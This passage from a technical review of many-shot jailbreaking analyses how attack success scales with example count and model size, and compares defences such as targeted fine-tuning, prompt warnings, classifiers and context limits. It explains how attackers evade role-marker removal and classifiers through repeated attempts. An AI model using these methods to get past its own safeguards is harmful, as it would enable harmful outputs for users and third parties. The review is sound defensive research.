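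The second term takes the place of the floor K and depends only on the model's size. C_N is its value for an imaginary model with no parameters, N_c sets the size at which the floor starts to fall substantially, and α_N determines how quickly it falls after that. (Anil and colleagues call this term the intercept here, although it is the floor of their original formula.)

Because the formula adds the two terms, going from five shots to 50 lowers the NLL by the same amount in every model, which multiplies the probability of the prepared answer by the same factor. A larger model starts from a lower NLL but doesn't learn faster from extra shots.

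The formula uses six parameters for the whole family, whereas a separate bounded power law for each of four models would need 16. Its close fit is therefore more impressive than a close fit to a single curve. But the formula can't hold indefinitely, because the NLL of even a long solution would then approach zero with enough shots and a large enough model.

The length of the answers may explain why the joint law doesn't seem to hold for the psychopathy questions. The NLLs in the plots are about 8 to 18 for TruthfulQA and 60 to 140 for GSM8K, so they are sums over many tokens. A larger model predicts ordinary wording better even without examples, which would lower the floor. A yes/no answer has almost no wording to predict. If this explanation is right, the two findings don't conflict, but we can infer little from the joint law about whether larger models are more willing to comply.

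### Why it matters whether size changes the exponent or the floor

The two patterns imply different risks as models grow. In the invented example below, C is 5 for every model, and an attack succeeds once the NLL falls to 0.7. In the first case, the floor is zero and each step up in size doubles the exponent. In the second, the exponent stays at 0.5 and each step up in size halves the floor.

| Model | Case 1: exponent | Case 1: shots needed | Case 2: floor | Case 2: shots needed |
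|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.3 | 702 | 0.8 | no number suffices |
| Second | 0.6 | 26 | 0.4 | 278 |
| Third | 1.2 | 5 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Largest | 2.4 | 2 | 0.1 | 69 |

If the exponent keeps rising, the attack eventually needs only a few examples, and limiting the length of prompts no longer helps. If only the floor falls, the attack always needs at least 51 shots, the number needed when the floor is zero. In that case, though, the smallest model resists prompts of any length and the next one doesn't, so a developer who tested only the smallest model would wrongly conclude that the whole family was safe.

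The two cases are hard to tell apart. A researcher who assumes a floor of zero can mistake a falling floor for a rising exponent. The next table shows the result of drawing a straight line on a log-log plot through the NLLs at four and 64 shots for each of the four models from the second case, whose true exponent is always 0.5.

| True floor | NLL at 4 shots | NLL at 64 shots | Apparent exponent |
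|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.300 | 1.425 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 2.900 | 1.025 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 2.700 | 0.825 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 2.600 | 0.725 | 0.46 |

The apparent exponent is 50% higher for the largest model than for the smallest, although all four learn equally fast. The gap between the smallest and largest models' curves is 0.7 at both four and 64 shots. If their exponents were 0.3 and 0.6, with no floor, the gap would vary with the number of shots. It would be zero at one shot, about 1.1 at four and about 0.55 at 1,000.

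Anil and colleagues don't say whether they fixed K at zero when they compared the Claude 2.0 models, so different floors could explain some of the difference in exponents. The effect is limited because a model's floor can't be higher than its lowest measured NLL.

### Trading shots for size

If both shots and size lower the NLL, a smaller model with more shots can match a larger model with fewer. Writing K(N) for the second term of the joint law and solving for the number of shots that gives an NLL of L, we get

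n = n_c·[(C_n / (L − K(N)))^(1/α_n) − 1]

The table uses invented values: C_n = 10, n_c = 2, C_N = 20, N_c = 1 billion, both exponents at 0.5, and a target L of 12.

| Parameters | Floor K(N) | Shots needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 14.1 | no number suffices |
| 3 billion | 10.0 | 48 |
| 8 billion | 6.7 | 5 |
| 15 billion | 5.0 | 2 |
| 99 billion | 2.0 | 0 |

Anil and colleagues describe the changes in shots as "proportional" to the changes in size, but under their formula the number of shots saved per added parameter isn't constant. Going from 3 to 8 billion parameters saves 43 shots, while going from 8 to 15 billion saves only three. Their plots of equal-NLL curves for the psychopathy questions, TruthfulQA and GSM8K have no numbers on the size axis, so readers can't work out from them how many shots a given increase in size would replace.

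Even with those numbers, such a curve would be hard to apply to long harmful answers. A large model with five shots and a small one with 48 might have the same NLL for different reasons. The large model might predict the wording better, while the small one has become more likely to comply.

### Evidence from open models

Arora and colleagues tested models with up to 405 billion parameters, but their tables compare how well each formula fits, not how quickly each model learns. They list the formulas' fitted parameters only for two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so the tables can't show whether the exponent rises with model size.

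The power law's error doesn't consistently rise or fall with model size either. On harmful requests, the relative error was 0.56 for the Llama model with one billion parameters, 0.81 for three billion, 0.20 for eight billion and 0.35 for 405 billion. Arora and colleagues divide the error by the average probability of the compliant phrase, so a high value may partly reflect how rarely a model complies. The two smaller models also belong to a later release, Llama 3.2, so the models differ in more than size.

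Their small models trained on artificial data allow a cleaner comparison. They came in seven sizes, up to 114 million parameters. The gain in efficiency from longer examples was clearest in the larger models. This fits the idea that larger models get more out of each shot, although even the largest of these is less than one-eighth the size of the smallest Llama model they tested.

The same experiments show that incomplete training can exaggerate the effect of model size. When all the models trained for the same number of steps, the smaller ones hadn't finished learning. Arora and colleagues then gave every model about the same amount of computation, so the smaller ones made more passes through the data. They found that some of the apparent differences in how models of different sizes responded to fine-tuning came mainly from the unfinished training. A comparison of commercial models could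 have the same problem if the developer trained the smaller ones less thoroughly.

### When examples contradict what a model has learned

In a jailbreak, the examples contradict what the model learned in safety training. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) studied a harmless version of this conflict in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They gave models examples with reversed labels, such as a favourable film review labelled "negative", and scored the answers against the true labels. On a task with two labels, accuracy well below 50% therefore meant that a model had followed the examples instead of its earlier knowledge.

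Given 16 examples of each label, text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's larger models at the time, scored 90.3% when the labels were correct and 22.5% when they were all reversed. Small models changed their answers much less. Google's PaLM is the best evidence that size matters, because its versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters had the same training data and procedure. PaLM's average accuracy fell as low as 31% with reversed labels.

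In another test, Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", so the models had to learn the labels' meaning from the examples. Additional examples improved larger models more than smaller ones in all three families they tested this way. This result is the closest parallel to the higher exponents in the Claude 2.0 family, but it concerns accuracy rather than NLL.

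Size alone didn't ensure that a model would follow reversed labels, however. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about 50%. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, made the PaLM models better at learning the meaning of "foo" and "bar", and the tuned 8-billion-parameter model almost matched the untuned 62-billion-parameter one. But it also made them less likely to follow reversed labels, and no tuned model scored below chance.

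A different kind of fine-tuning has the opposite effect. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) trained models on tasks with arbitrary symbols in place of meaningful labels. At every size, these models followed reversed labels much better than instruction-tuned ones did, although their training had included no reversed labels. How readily examples override what a model learned earlier therefore depends on its fine-tuning as well as its size.

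Later open models show this more clearly. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave models with 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight examples. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 lost when eight examples had reversed labels instead of correct ones. A larger loss means the examples had more influence.

| Task | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion |
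|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short film reviews | 17 | 9 | 30 |
| Sentiment of long film reviews | 24 | 11 | 38 |
| Hate speech | 37 | 12 | 32 |
| Duplicate questions | 10 | 5 | 19 |
| Paraphrases | 16 | 13 | 6 |

The largest model was the most influenced on three tasks and the least on one. The middle model was the least influenced on the other four. Influence did not rise or fall steadily with model size, though eight examples may be too few to reveal a difference in learning speed that matters at 200 examples.

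In Krishna Kumar's tests, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the true label for only 37.4% of short film reviews after eight examples with reversed labels, so it followed the examples in more than 60% of its answers. With four times as many examples, the much larger GPT-3 had averaged no lower than chance across its tasks. Krishna Kumar still concludes that models the size of Llama 3.1 8B can't override the usual meaning of labels at all. But the main measure behind this conclusion counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which no answer can do, so it is zero by definition.

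The instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model lost less accuracy than the base version on four of the five tasks. The two versions are the same size, so this difference comes from training. When comparing a small chat model with a large one, it's easy to mistake such a difference for an effect of size, especially if the developer trained them differently. Anil and colleagues don't report whether every model in the Claude 2.0 family received the same amount of reinforcement learning.

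*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) argues from theory that smaller models focus on the most important features of the examples, while larger ones pick up more features and so are more easily distracted by noise. If so, the sensitivity that helps a large model learn an unusual task could also make it easier to mislead.

### Size and other attacks

Research on other attacks has found no consistent relationship between model size and vulnerability. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) found that a different jailbreak succeeded more often on the larger chat models in several families, by about 8 to 12 percentage points on average. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three reward models, which score other models' answers during training. The one with three billion parameters was generally more robust than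 those with one billion and eight billion.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger models weren't reliably more robust without safety training. But adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks, became more effective as models grew. A larger model could therefore learn faster from harmful examples and benefit more from training against them. In the settings tested, attackers still gained more than defenders when both doubled their computation. The paper suggests that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues as models grow.

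## Does safety training lower the exponent or only delay the attack?

In experiments at Anthropic, safety training raised the intercept of the curve but left the exponent roughly unchanged, so an attacker needed more shots but could still succeed. In a later study, training flattened the curve of a small open model, in some tests completely. But the test prompts were no longer than the training prompts, so the result may not extend to longer attacks.

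### Ordinary safety training

Anil and colleagues measured the NLL of harmful answers at several points during a model's training to see whether more of the usual training would solve the problem. They tracked the insult test through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but deceptive requests only through reinforcement learning.

Harmful answers became less likely as training went on, but the exponent didn't fall in any of these runs. Anil and colleagues conclude that scaling up ordinary training won't protect a model at every prompt length. It only delays the attack, and combining the attack with another jailbreak can shorten the delay.

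The exponents are weaker evidence than they seem that safety training only delays the attack, because the answers are long and most of their negative log-likelihood (NLL) reflects wording. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half of the time after about eight shots, so if the NLL falls by several more units after that, nearly all of the fall must come from better predictions of wording. An unchanged slope in that range shows that training preserved the model's ability to imitate insults, but not whether it changed the model's willingness to insult.

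The sampled responses are more direct evidence. Claude 2.0 still complied with most deceptive requests at 205 shots after completing its safety training, regardless of how that training affected the exponent.

### The temperature check

The intercept rose sharply during reinforcement learning. One explanation Anil and colleagues considered is that reinforcement learning can make a model more confident in general, much as lowering its temperature would.

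A model gives every possible next token a score, divides the scores by the temperature T, and converts the results into probabilities. At a low temperature, the tokens with the highest scores get almost all the probability. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and the harmful one scores 4 points lower. At T = 1, its probability is 1.8% and its NLL is 4.0. At T = 0.5, the gap doubles to 8 points and the NLL becomes 8.0.

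For unlikely tokens, halving the temperature roughly doubles the NLL, whatever its initial value. On a log-log plot, this raises the curve's intercept but leaves its slope, and so the exponent, unchanged, even though the model has learned nothing about harm.

Anil and colleagues recalculated Claude 2.0's insult curve at six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. If greater confidence had caused the rise, a higher temperature should have brought the curve back to roughly its earlier level. The best setting, 1.3, lowered the NLL only a little compared with the rise during reinforcement learning. Greater confidence therefore isn't the main cause, at least if training sharpened all the model's predictions equally. A single temperature can't correct for training that sharpened predictions much more on some kinds of text than on others.

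### Training against the attack

Anil and colleagues next trained models on the attack itself. For supervised fine-tuning, they built prompts with 1 to 10 shots. The questions in the shots, the answers in the shots and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, which gives eight combinations. The final answer was always harmless, to teach the model to answer well regardless of the examples. The training used about 1.07 billion tokens.

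They then tested the model with up to 30 shots, three times the longest training prompt. Much as with ordinary training, harmful answers became less likely at the start, but the exponent changed little. The floor K didn't shift noticeably either.

The reinforcement-learning version used a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. Anil and colleagues replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot prompts of up to 10 shots. Whenever the attack worked, a separate scoring model penalised the harmful response. As before, the intercept rose and the exponent stayed the same. Changing the share of attack prompts, up to half of the mix, made no qualitative difference.

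Enough supervised fine-tuning did remove the slope for harmless answers, so adding harmless examples to the prompt no longer made a harmless answer more likely. This is presumably because the model already gave such answers without the examples.

During reinforcement learning, by contrast, the NLL of the prepared harmless answers rose, even though the training rewarded harmless behaviour. Anil and colleagues suggest this happened because the model's style had moved away from the wording of those answers. The same shift could also have raised the NLL of the harmful answers, so part of the higher intercept may be unrelated to refusal.

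The unchanged exponent is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Training on harmless final answers teaches a model not to comply, but it doesn't stop the model from picking up the style of harmful answers as it reads them. Even a model that always refused would assign a higher probability to a prepared harmful answer after 30 examples in the same style than after one.

In the invented example below, 30 shots reduce the wording part of the NLL from 120 to 100 in both models. The first model complies one time in a thousand at the start and every time by the end. The second complies one time in a million at every length.

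| Model | NLL at 1 shot | NLL at 30 shots | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to the attack | 126.9 | 100.0 | 0.07 |
| Resists completely | 133.8 | 113.8 | 0.05 |

These curves have a higher intercept and a slightly lower exponent, so a researcher who looked only at them might conclude that the defence had failed. Judging the models' own responses would have shown whether it had. Anil and colleagues evaluated the specially trained models by NLL instead, so their results show that this training didn't stop the models from learning from harmful examples, but they don't show how often the models would have complied.

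Anil and colleagues don't rule out that a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning could work, but they expect one without unwanted side effects to be hard to find.

### A study in which the slope flattened

Ackerman and Panickssery reached the opposite result when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Based on their sampling scheme, roughly 2,400 were attacks, and the rest were ordinary conversations and number-sequence tasks meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

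The attacks contained 8 to 65 shots of insults or 8 to 49 shots of harmful requests. Each ended with an appropriate answer, either a refusal or a reply without insults, and the model learned only from that final answer. Half of the attacks used the model's real role markers, which separate the user's messages from the assistant's. The other half placed the invented dialogue inside a single user message, with randomly chosen labels.

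The random labels matter because a company that hosts a model can use a second defence, called input sanitisation, which deletes the real role markers from anything a user submits. An attacker then has to mark the speakers in some other way. Ackerman and Panickssery tested sanitisation and the training separately and together, on 100 final questions for each dataset. The tests included two sets of harmful requests kept out of the training data.

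The table shows the slope, which is the change in the logarithm of the NLL per token each time the number of shots doubled. A negative slope means that the harmful answer became more likely as shots were added.

| Test | Markers removed, no training | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | −0.003 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
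| Harmful requests, set 3 | −0.007 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

For insults, the slope was also −0.013 with neither defence. Training raised it to 0.001, which is nearly flat. On set 2, training turned the slope positive, so longer attacks made the prepared answers less likely.

The model had trained on set 1 but not on sets 2 and 3, so the defence carried over to new requests. Strangely, set 1 was the only set on which a clear downward slope remained.

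The intercepts hardly changed. With the markers removed, training raised the intercept from 0.05 to 0.10 on set 1 and from 0.18 to 0.21 on set 2, lowered it from 0.19 to 0.18 on set 3, and left it at 0.37 on insults. In the experiments of Anil and colleagues, by contrast, only the intercept changed, while the slope stayed the same.

Ackerman and Panickssery's two language-model judges also assessed the defended versions on the longest attacks. The table compares the defended versions' shares of inappropriate responses with the original model's.

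| Test | No defence | Markers removed | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 44–46% | 1% | 2% | 2–3% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 21–22% | 0% | 4% | 0–1% |
| Insults | 96–97% | 54–73% | 0–3% | 1–2% |

These numbers are more convincing than the slopes because they are based on what the model did. Training nearly eliminated successful attacks in all four tests. Removing the markers was just as effective against harmful requests but failed to prevent most insults. Removing them may protect larger models less if, as Ackerman and Panickssery suspect, it works partly because a small model has difficulty with unfamiliar labels.

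The responses also show that the NLL is only loosely related to compliance. On set 1 with the markers removed, 48 shots lowered the untrained model's NLL to slightly below 1.0 per token, the level at which Ackerman and Panickssery expected jailbreaks to begin, but 99% of its responses were still appropriate.

This casts doubt on their forecast that the trained model would reach that level at around 256 shots. With the fitted intercept of 0.10 and slope of −0.011 for the real markers, the line reaches it at about 550 shots, and the stated uncertainty in the slope alone gives a range of about 200 to 2,200. We can say with some confidence only that, on set 1, the trained model was still learning from the attack, though slowly.

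A flat slope isn't always a sign of safety. In most of their experiments, Ackerman and Panickssery trained the model only on the appropriate final answer. When they also trained it to predict some of the invented assistant's harmful messages, the slopes became much flatter. They had hoped this would teach the model to distinguish the invented assistant from itself, but they abandoned the method as too dangerous because the model might also have been learning the harmful behaviour. Learning the wording of harmful answers in advance could also flatten the curve, since the model would then have less to learn from the prompt.

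### Side effects of the training

A defence that made a model ignore examples would hurt the many users who rely on examples to explain what they want. Ackerman and Panickssery tested for this with a task that the model could learn only from the prompt. Each example was a string of 16 zeros and ones, followed by the word "even" or "odd" for each digit, with no instructions. Given between one and 64 examples, the trained model did about as well as the original.

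This is good evidence that a model can resist the attack and still learn from examples, but the test is fairly easy to pass. The training data included number sequences specifically to protect this ability, and labelling digits doesn't contradict anything the model has already learned. A harder test would use a harmless task that does contradict earlier learning, such as the reversed film-review labels in the experiments on model size. A model trained not to follow examples of bad behaviour might also fail to follow examples that are only unusual.

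After the training, the model refused significantly fewer of 200 harmless requests that look harmful than before, and about the same number of 200 truly harmful ones. Its score on MT-Bench, a standard test of conversation, fell from 7.85 to 7.73, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The judges did notice a change in style. When they compared the two models' replies at the end of long harmless conversations, they preferred the original model's reply 52% to 59% of the time and the trained model's 18% to 23% of the time. But they preferred the trained model's refusals, which were less generic and more helpful in tone. Ackerman and Panickssery think a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would reduce the change.

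### Why the two studies disagree

| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0 family | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Shots in training | 1–10 | 8–49 or 8–65 |
| Shots in testing | 1–30 | 0–48 |
| Amount of training | Up to 1.07 billion tokens (supervised) | About 4,000 examples |
| NLL | Sum over the answer | Average per token |
| Effect on the slope | Largely unchanged | Flatter, often close to zero |

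The most important difference is in the prompt lengths tested. Anil and colleagues tested prompts up to three times as long as any in the training data, while Ackerman and Panickssery tested none longer than those in training. An attacker can choose a length that the developer never trained on, so a defence has to work at those lengths too, and Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment doesn't show that theirs does.

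Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the curve might start to fall again in longer prompts. They consider this unlikely because Anil and colleagues saw no change of slope even at hundreds of shots. But that observation comes mostly from models not trained against the attack. A model trained on up to 65 shots could have learned to recognise attacks of about that size, and the older curves don't show how it would respond to 500. Ackerman and Panickssery also suggest that training on longer attacks might solve the problem. That would work as long as the developer could train on prompts as long as the context window.

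Length can't explain the whole disagreement, though. If Anil and colleagues' training had flattened the curve up to 10 shots and then failed, their plots should have shown a bend near 10 shots. They report only a higher curve with about the same exponent. Unless wording hid the effect, something else must have kept their training from working even at the lengths seen in training.

The amount of training probably isn't the reason. The 4,000 examples have at most 8,192 tokens each, so they total at most 33 million tokens, about a thirtieth of what Anil and colleagues used. The choice between summing and averaging probably isn't the reason either, because dividing by the number of tokens doesn't change the exponent when answers are about equally long.

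Ackerman and Panickssery credit the random role labels. They write that without these labels, the fine-tuned model didn't generalise beyond its training set. This is plausible, because a model that sees only one format could learn a narrow rule about that format, while one that sees many has to learn what the attacks have in common. But the two studies also differ in the model, the stage of training and the other data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the labels.

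### Meta's countermeasure

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta used a similar kind of training, fine-tuning its models on examples of safe behaviour in response to prompts that demonstrated unsafe behaviour. Meta credits this training with neutralising 256-shot attacks.

If the claim holds generally, targeted training works against attacks more than five times as long as those Ackerman and Panickssery tested. But Meta counted unsafe responses and unnecessary refusals to evaluate the defence, which doesn't show whether training lowered the exponent or only raised the intercept enough to stop attacks of up to 256 shots.

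Meta's test may also have been easier to pass. It checked whether unsafe behaviour in the earlier messages would carry over to an unrelated final request, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery drew the final question from the same dataset as the shots. Changing the topic often weakened the attack in Anthropic's experiments, so this difference could partly explain why attacks succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with no further training, despite Meta's claim.

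### What training changes in the Bayesian account

In the Bayesian formula of Arora and colleagues, training could lower the prior over tasks, ρ, which here is the probability of a complying assistant before any shots. A lower ρ only delays the attack. Training could also lower P₊, the probability of a harmful answer once the model is certain that the assistant complies, which they describe as the model's knowledge of the task. A lower P₊ raises the floor, −ln P₊, and could protect a model against attacks of any length.

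They first tested this on their small models, which had learned to predict symbols from five random processes. They fine-tuned each model on only one process, then measured whether examples in the prompt could make it predict the other four again. Those four processes stand for the unwanted behaviour that a jailbreak brings back.

A small amount of supervised fine-tuning strongly changed the prior but left the model's knowledge of the other processes mostly intact, so enough examples in the prompt could still bring them back. As training increased, the prior shifted abruptly towards the favoured process. Larger models needed more training before this happened. With enough fine-tuning, the models also became worse at predicting the other processes.

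Larger models therefore needed more training to suppress the unwanted behaviour. This adds to the concern that larger models could be harder to protect, though all the models tested were tiny.

Arora and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one. It altered the model's knowledge of all five processes and made the model worse at predicting even the favoured one. The method rewards only the difference between the two answers, so both can become less likely as long as the worse one falls further.

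Preference training therefore changed more than the prior, as an effective defence must, but it also damaged the wanted behaviour. That damage has no practical consequence in a toy model with five processes. In a real model, a developer who wanted to lower P₊ for dangerous requests would have to remove the ability to answer them without also removing the chemistry, programming or persuasion skills that harmless requests need.

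Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned model had lower priors for complying with harmful requests and for giving the malign answers on three personality tests. But with enough shots, the posterior came close to 1 in both versions. They conclude that instruction tuning changed the prior but not the underlying knowledge, and suggest that developers may use too little compute for tuning, relative to pretraining, to do more.

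This agrees with Anthropic's finding of a higher intercept and an unchanged exponent. For the harmful requests, Arora and colleagues measured a short, fixed phrase, which avoids much of the problem with wording. Still, the priors are fitted rather than measured directly, so their values depend on the Bayesian formula.

### How much delay a lower prior buys

In the Bayesian formula, each shot multiplies the odds of a complying assistant by the same factor,

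r = (P₊/P₋)ˢ

where P₋ is the probability of the harmful answer from a refusing assistant and s is the strength of a shot. If training divides the starting odds by F, the attacker needs enough extra shots to multiply them by F again:

r^(extra shots) = F, so extra shots = ln F / ln r

Suppose training makes a complying assistant a thousand times less plausible and each shot multiplies the odds by 1.1. The attacker then needs

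ln 1,000 / ln 1.1 ≈ 72

extra shots. At 270 tokens per exchange, that is about 19,000 tokens, or 2% of a million-token context window.

The value r = 1.1 is invented but plausible. For harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues fitted a strength of 0.035, which gives r ≈ 1.1 if a complying assistant is 15 times as likely as a refusing one to give the harmful answer. The number of extra shots the attacker needs after the same training depends heavily on r, falling from about 700 at r = 1.01 to only 10 at r = 2.

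This is a fixed addition to the number of shots, whereas a higher intercept in the power law multiplies it. The next table compares the two for a one-word answer. In each row, the answer starts out a thousand times less likely than in the row above, and the attack succeeds when the answer's probability reaches about 50%. The power law has an exponent of 0.5 and a floor of zero, with C equal to the starting NLL.

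| Starting probability | Starting NLL | Shots needed, Bayesian (r = 1.1) | Shots needed, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 6.9 | 72 | 99 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 145 | 397 |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 217 | 894 |
| 1 in a trillion | 27.6 | 290 | 1,589 |

Each further thousandfold reduction adds about 72 shots in the Bayesian column. In the power-law column, the additions grow from about 300 shots to 500 and then 700. If the power law is right, a developer gets more protection from each round of training than from the last, whereas under the Bayesian formula every round adds the same short delay.

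Even under the power law, protection is limited. A million-token window holds about 3,700 exchanges of 270 tokens. With an exponent of 0.5, the starting probability would have to be below about one in 10¹⁸ for the attack to fill the window before succeeding. A lower exponent would make this requirement much easier to meet, because the same rise in the intercept would multiply the number of shots needed by far more.

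The Bayesian formula also suggests why training on the attack could do more than lower the prior. Harmful examples raise the odds of a harmful answer because a complying assistant is more likely than a refusing one to have produced them. Suppose a model has learned from training that prompts full of harmful answers often end with a refusal. The examples are then about equally likely whether the next answer will be harmful or not, so P₊/P₋ for the examples and r are both close to 1, and extra shots barely change the odds. The slope on a log-log plot would be close to zero.

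That would fit the flat slopes in three of the four tests on the trained Llama model. It doesn't explain why Anthropic's targeted training failed, since those prompts also ended with harmless answers. Perhaps the model didn't generalise from ten shots, or it did learn to refuse and the slope didn't flatten only because of how the prepared answers were worded.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* gives a different account of how the prompt undoes safety training. It reports that harmful examples shift the model's internal representation of the final request away from the region associated with refusal, by an amount that depends on the number of examples. This roughly resembles fine-tuning, although the weights don't change. Safety training would then set only where the representation starts, and the prompt would move it from there.

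The paper's remedy therefore adds one fixed example of safe behaviour to the end of the prompt, after the harmful examples, to push the representation back without changing the weights. If the shift keeps growing with the number of shots rather than levelling off, one example may not be enough for very long prompts.

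## What does this mean for the safety of models with long contexts?

A million-token window holds thousands of examples, so developers can't rely on attackers running out of space. Developers can train the model to resist the attack. Without changing its weights, they can also add warnings, filter inputs and outputs, or restrict what a user can send. In one of Anthropic's tests, a short warning cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Long prompts without harmful examples can also change how often a model refuses, with refusals rising in some models and falling in others.

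### Who is exposed

The basic attack works only if the sender can write the assistant's side of the conversation. ChatGPT and Claude.ai didn't allow this in 2024, but an API, the interface through which software sends prompts to a model, usually does. APIs allow it because the model keeps no memory between requests, so an application often has to resend the earlier conversation with each one. Developers also use this access to write sample answers that show the model what they want.

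A provider could keep its own record of each conversation and reject any assistant message that its model hadn't written. But this would prevent developers from supplying ordinary worked examples as assistant messages. It wouldn't stop every attack either. When Ackerman and Panickssery removed the real role markers from the attack, Llama 3.1 8B still gave insulting replies more than half the time.

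Restrictions on the interface don't protect open models, because anyone who runs one controls the whole prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery recommend training these models to resist many-shot jailbreaking, since the developer can't ensure that whoever hosts them will filter the input. They also point out that users who hold a model's weights can undo any safety training. Someone who can do that has little need for a long prompt, so the attack matters most for capable models that outsiders can reach only through an API, where attackers control only the prompt.

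### Warnings and refusals added to the prompt

Anil and colleagues tested two defences that change only the prompt. In the first, devised by Wei and colleagues in 2023, they placed 20 harmful questions, each followed by a refusal from Claude 2.0, before the attack. In the second, they placed a paragraph before the attack warning the model that the question might be a trick, and a one-sentence reminder after the final question. They tried both against attacks with 8 to 205 shots. At 205 shots, the results were:

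| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| 20 refusals before the attack | 54% |
| Warnings before and after the attack | 2% |

The paper's main text attributes these figures to deceptive requests, but its appendix describes 256 questions drawn from all the categories. The appendix is probably right, because 61% is much closer to the undefended model's average compliance across the four categories in the main experiment (59% at 205 shots) than to its compliance with deceptive requests (73%).

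The refusals may have failed because there were too few. If each one cancelled one harmful example, an attack with 205 shots would be as effective as one with 185. Interpolating between the main experiment's results at 128 and 205 shots suggests that this would lower the average success rate by about three percentage points. The measured drop of seven points is compatible with that, since each rate has a standard error of about three points. If refusals do cancel harmful examples one for one, a defender would have to add them as fast as the attacker adds examples, which Anil and colleagues consider impractical.

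A warning can counter many examples if it changes how the model interprets them. The reminder also comes immediately before the answer. Anil and colleagues didn't test the two parts of the warning separately, so the reminder alone may account for most of the effect.

The 2% is about five responses out of 256, roughly the number of mistakes expected from a judge with 98% accuracy, so the true rate could be close to zero. The warnings kept success low at every length tested, but 205 shots would fill only about 7% of a million-token window.

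Anil and colleagues didn't measure how the warnings affect ordinary use, and they list this as future work. A model that receives a warning with every question might refuse more harmless requests or answer them more cautiously. Without that measurement, we can't tell whether these effects are small enough to justify applying the defence to every prompt.

Anthropic's announcement of the work by Anil and colleagues attributes the fall from 61% to 2% to a technique involving "classification and modification of the prompt" before the model receives it. The paper describes only the modification, applied to every test prompt, and mentions no classifier that decides which prompts to change. The figures are identical, so both accounts presumably refer to the same experiment.

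If only prompts that a classifier flags as suspicious get the warning, most users' prompts won't include it, but any attack the classifier misses will reach the model unchanged. The paper's 2% attack success rate doesn't account for such misses.

### Classifiers

An input classifier examines the prompt before the model answers, and an output classifier examines the answer before the user sees it. An input classifier should recognise the standard attack fairly easily, because the prompt contains dozens or hundreds of harmful exchanges. But Kim and colleagues found that some long prompts weakened refusals even when the examples were harmless. An input classifier that checks only for harmful examples would let those prompts through.

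An output classifier doesn't have this problem, because a harmful answer looks much the same whatever came before it. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier blocks 95% of harmful answers regardless of the prompt's length. An attack that would otherwise succeed 61% of the time then succeeds about 3% of the time. Even if enough shots make the model comply every time, no more than 5% of attempts succeed. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, the classifier keeps −ln(success rate) from falling below 3.0, a floor that ordinary safety training doesn't create.

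This limit applies to each attempt, and an attacker can keep trying. If the classifier's misses were independent, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success against a model that always complies. To prevent this, a provider would have to notice the blocked attempts and restrict the account. The misses may instead cluster on particular kinds of request, and then an attacker could succeed repeatedly with those and never with others.

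Classifiers add computation and can raise false alarms. An input classifier has to process the whole prompt, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If an output classifier wrongly blocked one harmless answer in a thousand, a service with ten million harmless answers a day would block 10,000 of them.

Classifiers also complicate comparisons between models. Kim and colleagues left out most commercial models because built-in safety filters prevented direct analysis, but included Gemini 1.5 Pro because its filters could be switched off. A success rate measured without filters applies to the model itself, and may greatly overstate the risk from a product that has them.

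### Limits on the length of the prompt

In its announcement, Anthropic calls a shorter context window the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but rejects it because users would lose the benefits of long inputs. Claude 2.0 still refused nearly all policy-violating requests at eight shots, so its window would have to be limited to about that length. At 270 to 340 tokens per exchange, eight shots take up about 2,200 to 2,700 tokens, or six pages.

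Even this limit wouldn't have stopped every form of the attack. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after about eight examples, and Llama 2 took on the malign personality within its 4,096-token window. A short window helps against behaviours that take many examples to bring out, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

Limiting the length of prompts would hurt some tasks more than others. Bertsch and colleagues saw large gains in classification from a thousand examples, while Honda and colleagues saw none from hundreds of examples on mathematics problems. Most long prompts aren't collections of worked examples, though, and a six-page limit would also prevent models from reading a book, a large program or the record of a long project.

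A provider could limit the number of assistant messages a customer can supply, or require approval for very long prompts. Most users could still submit long documents under either measure. But neither would address how refusals weaken in long prompts that contain no harmful examples.

### Would a full cure damage in-context learning?

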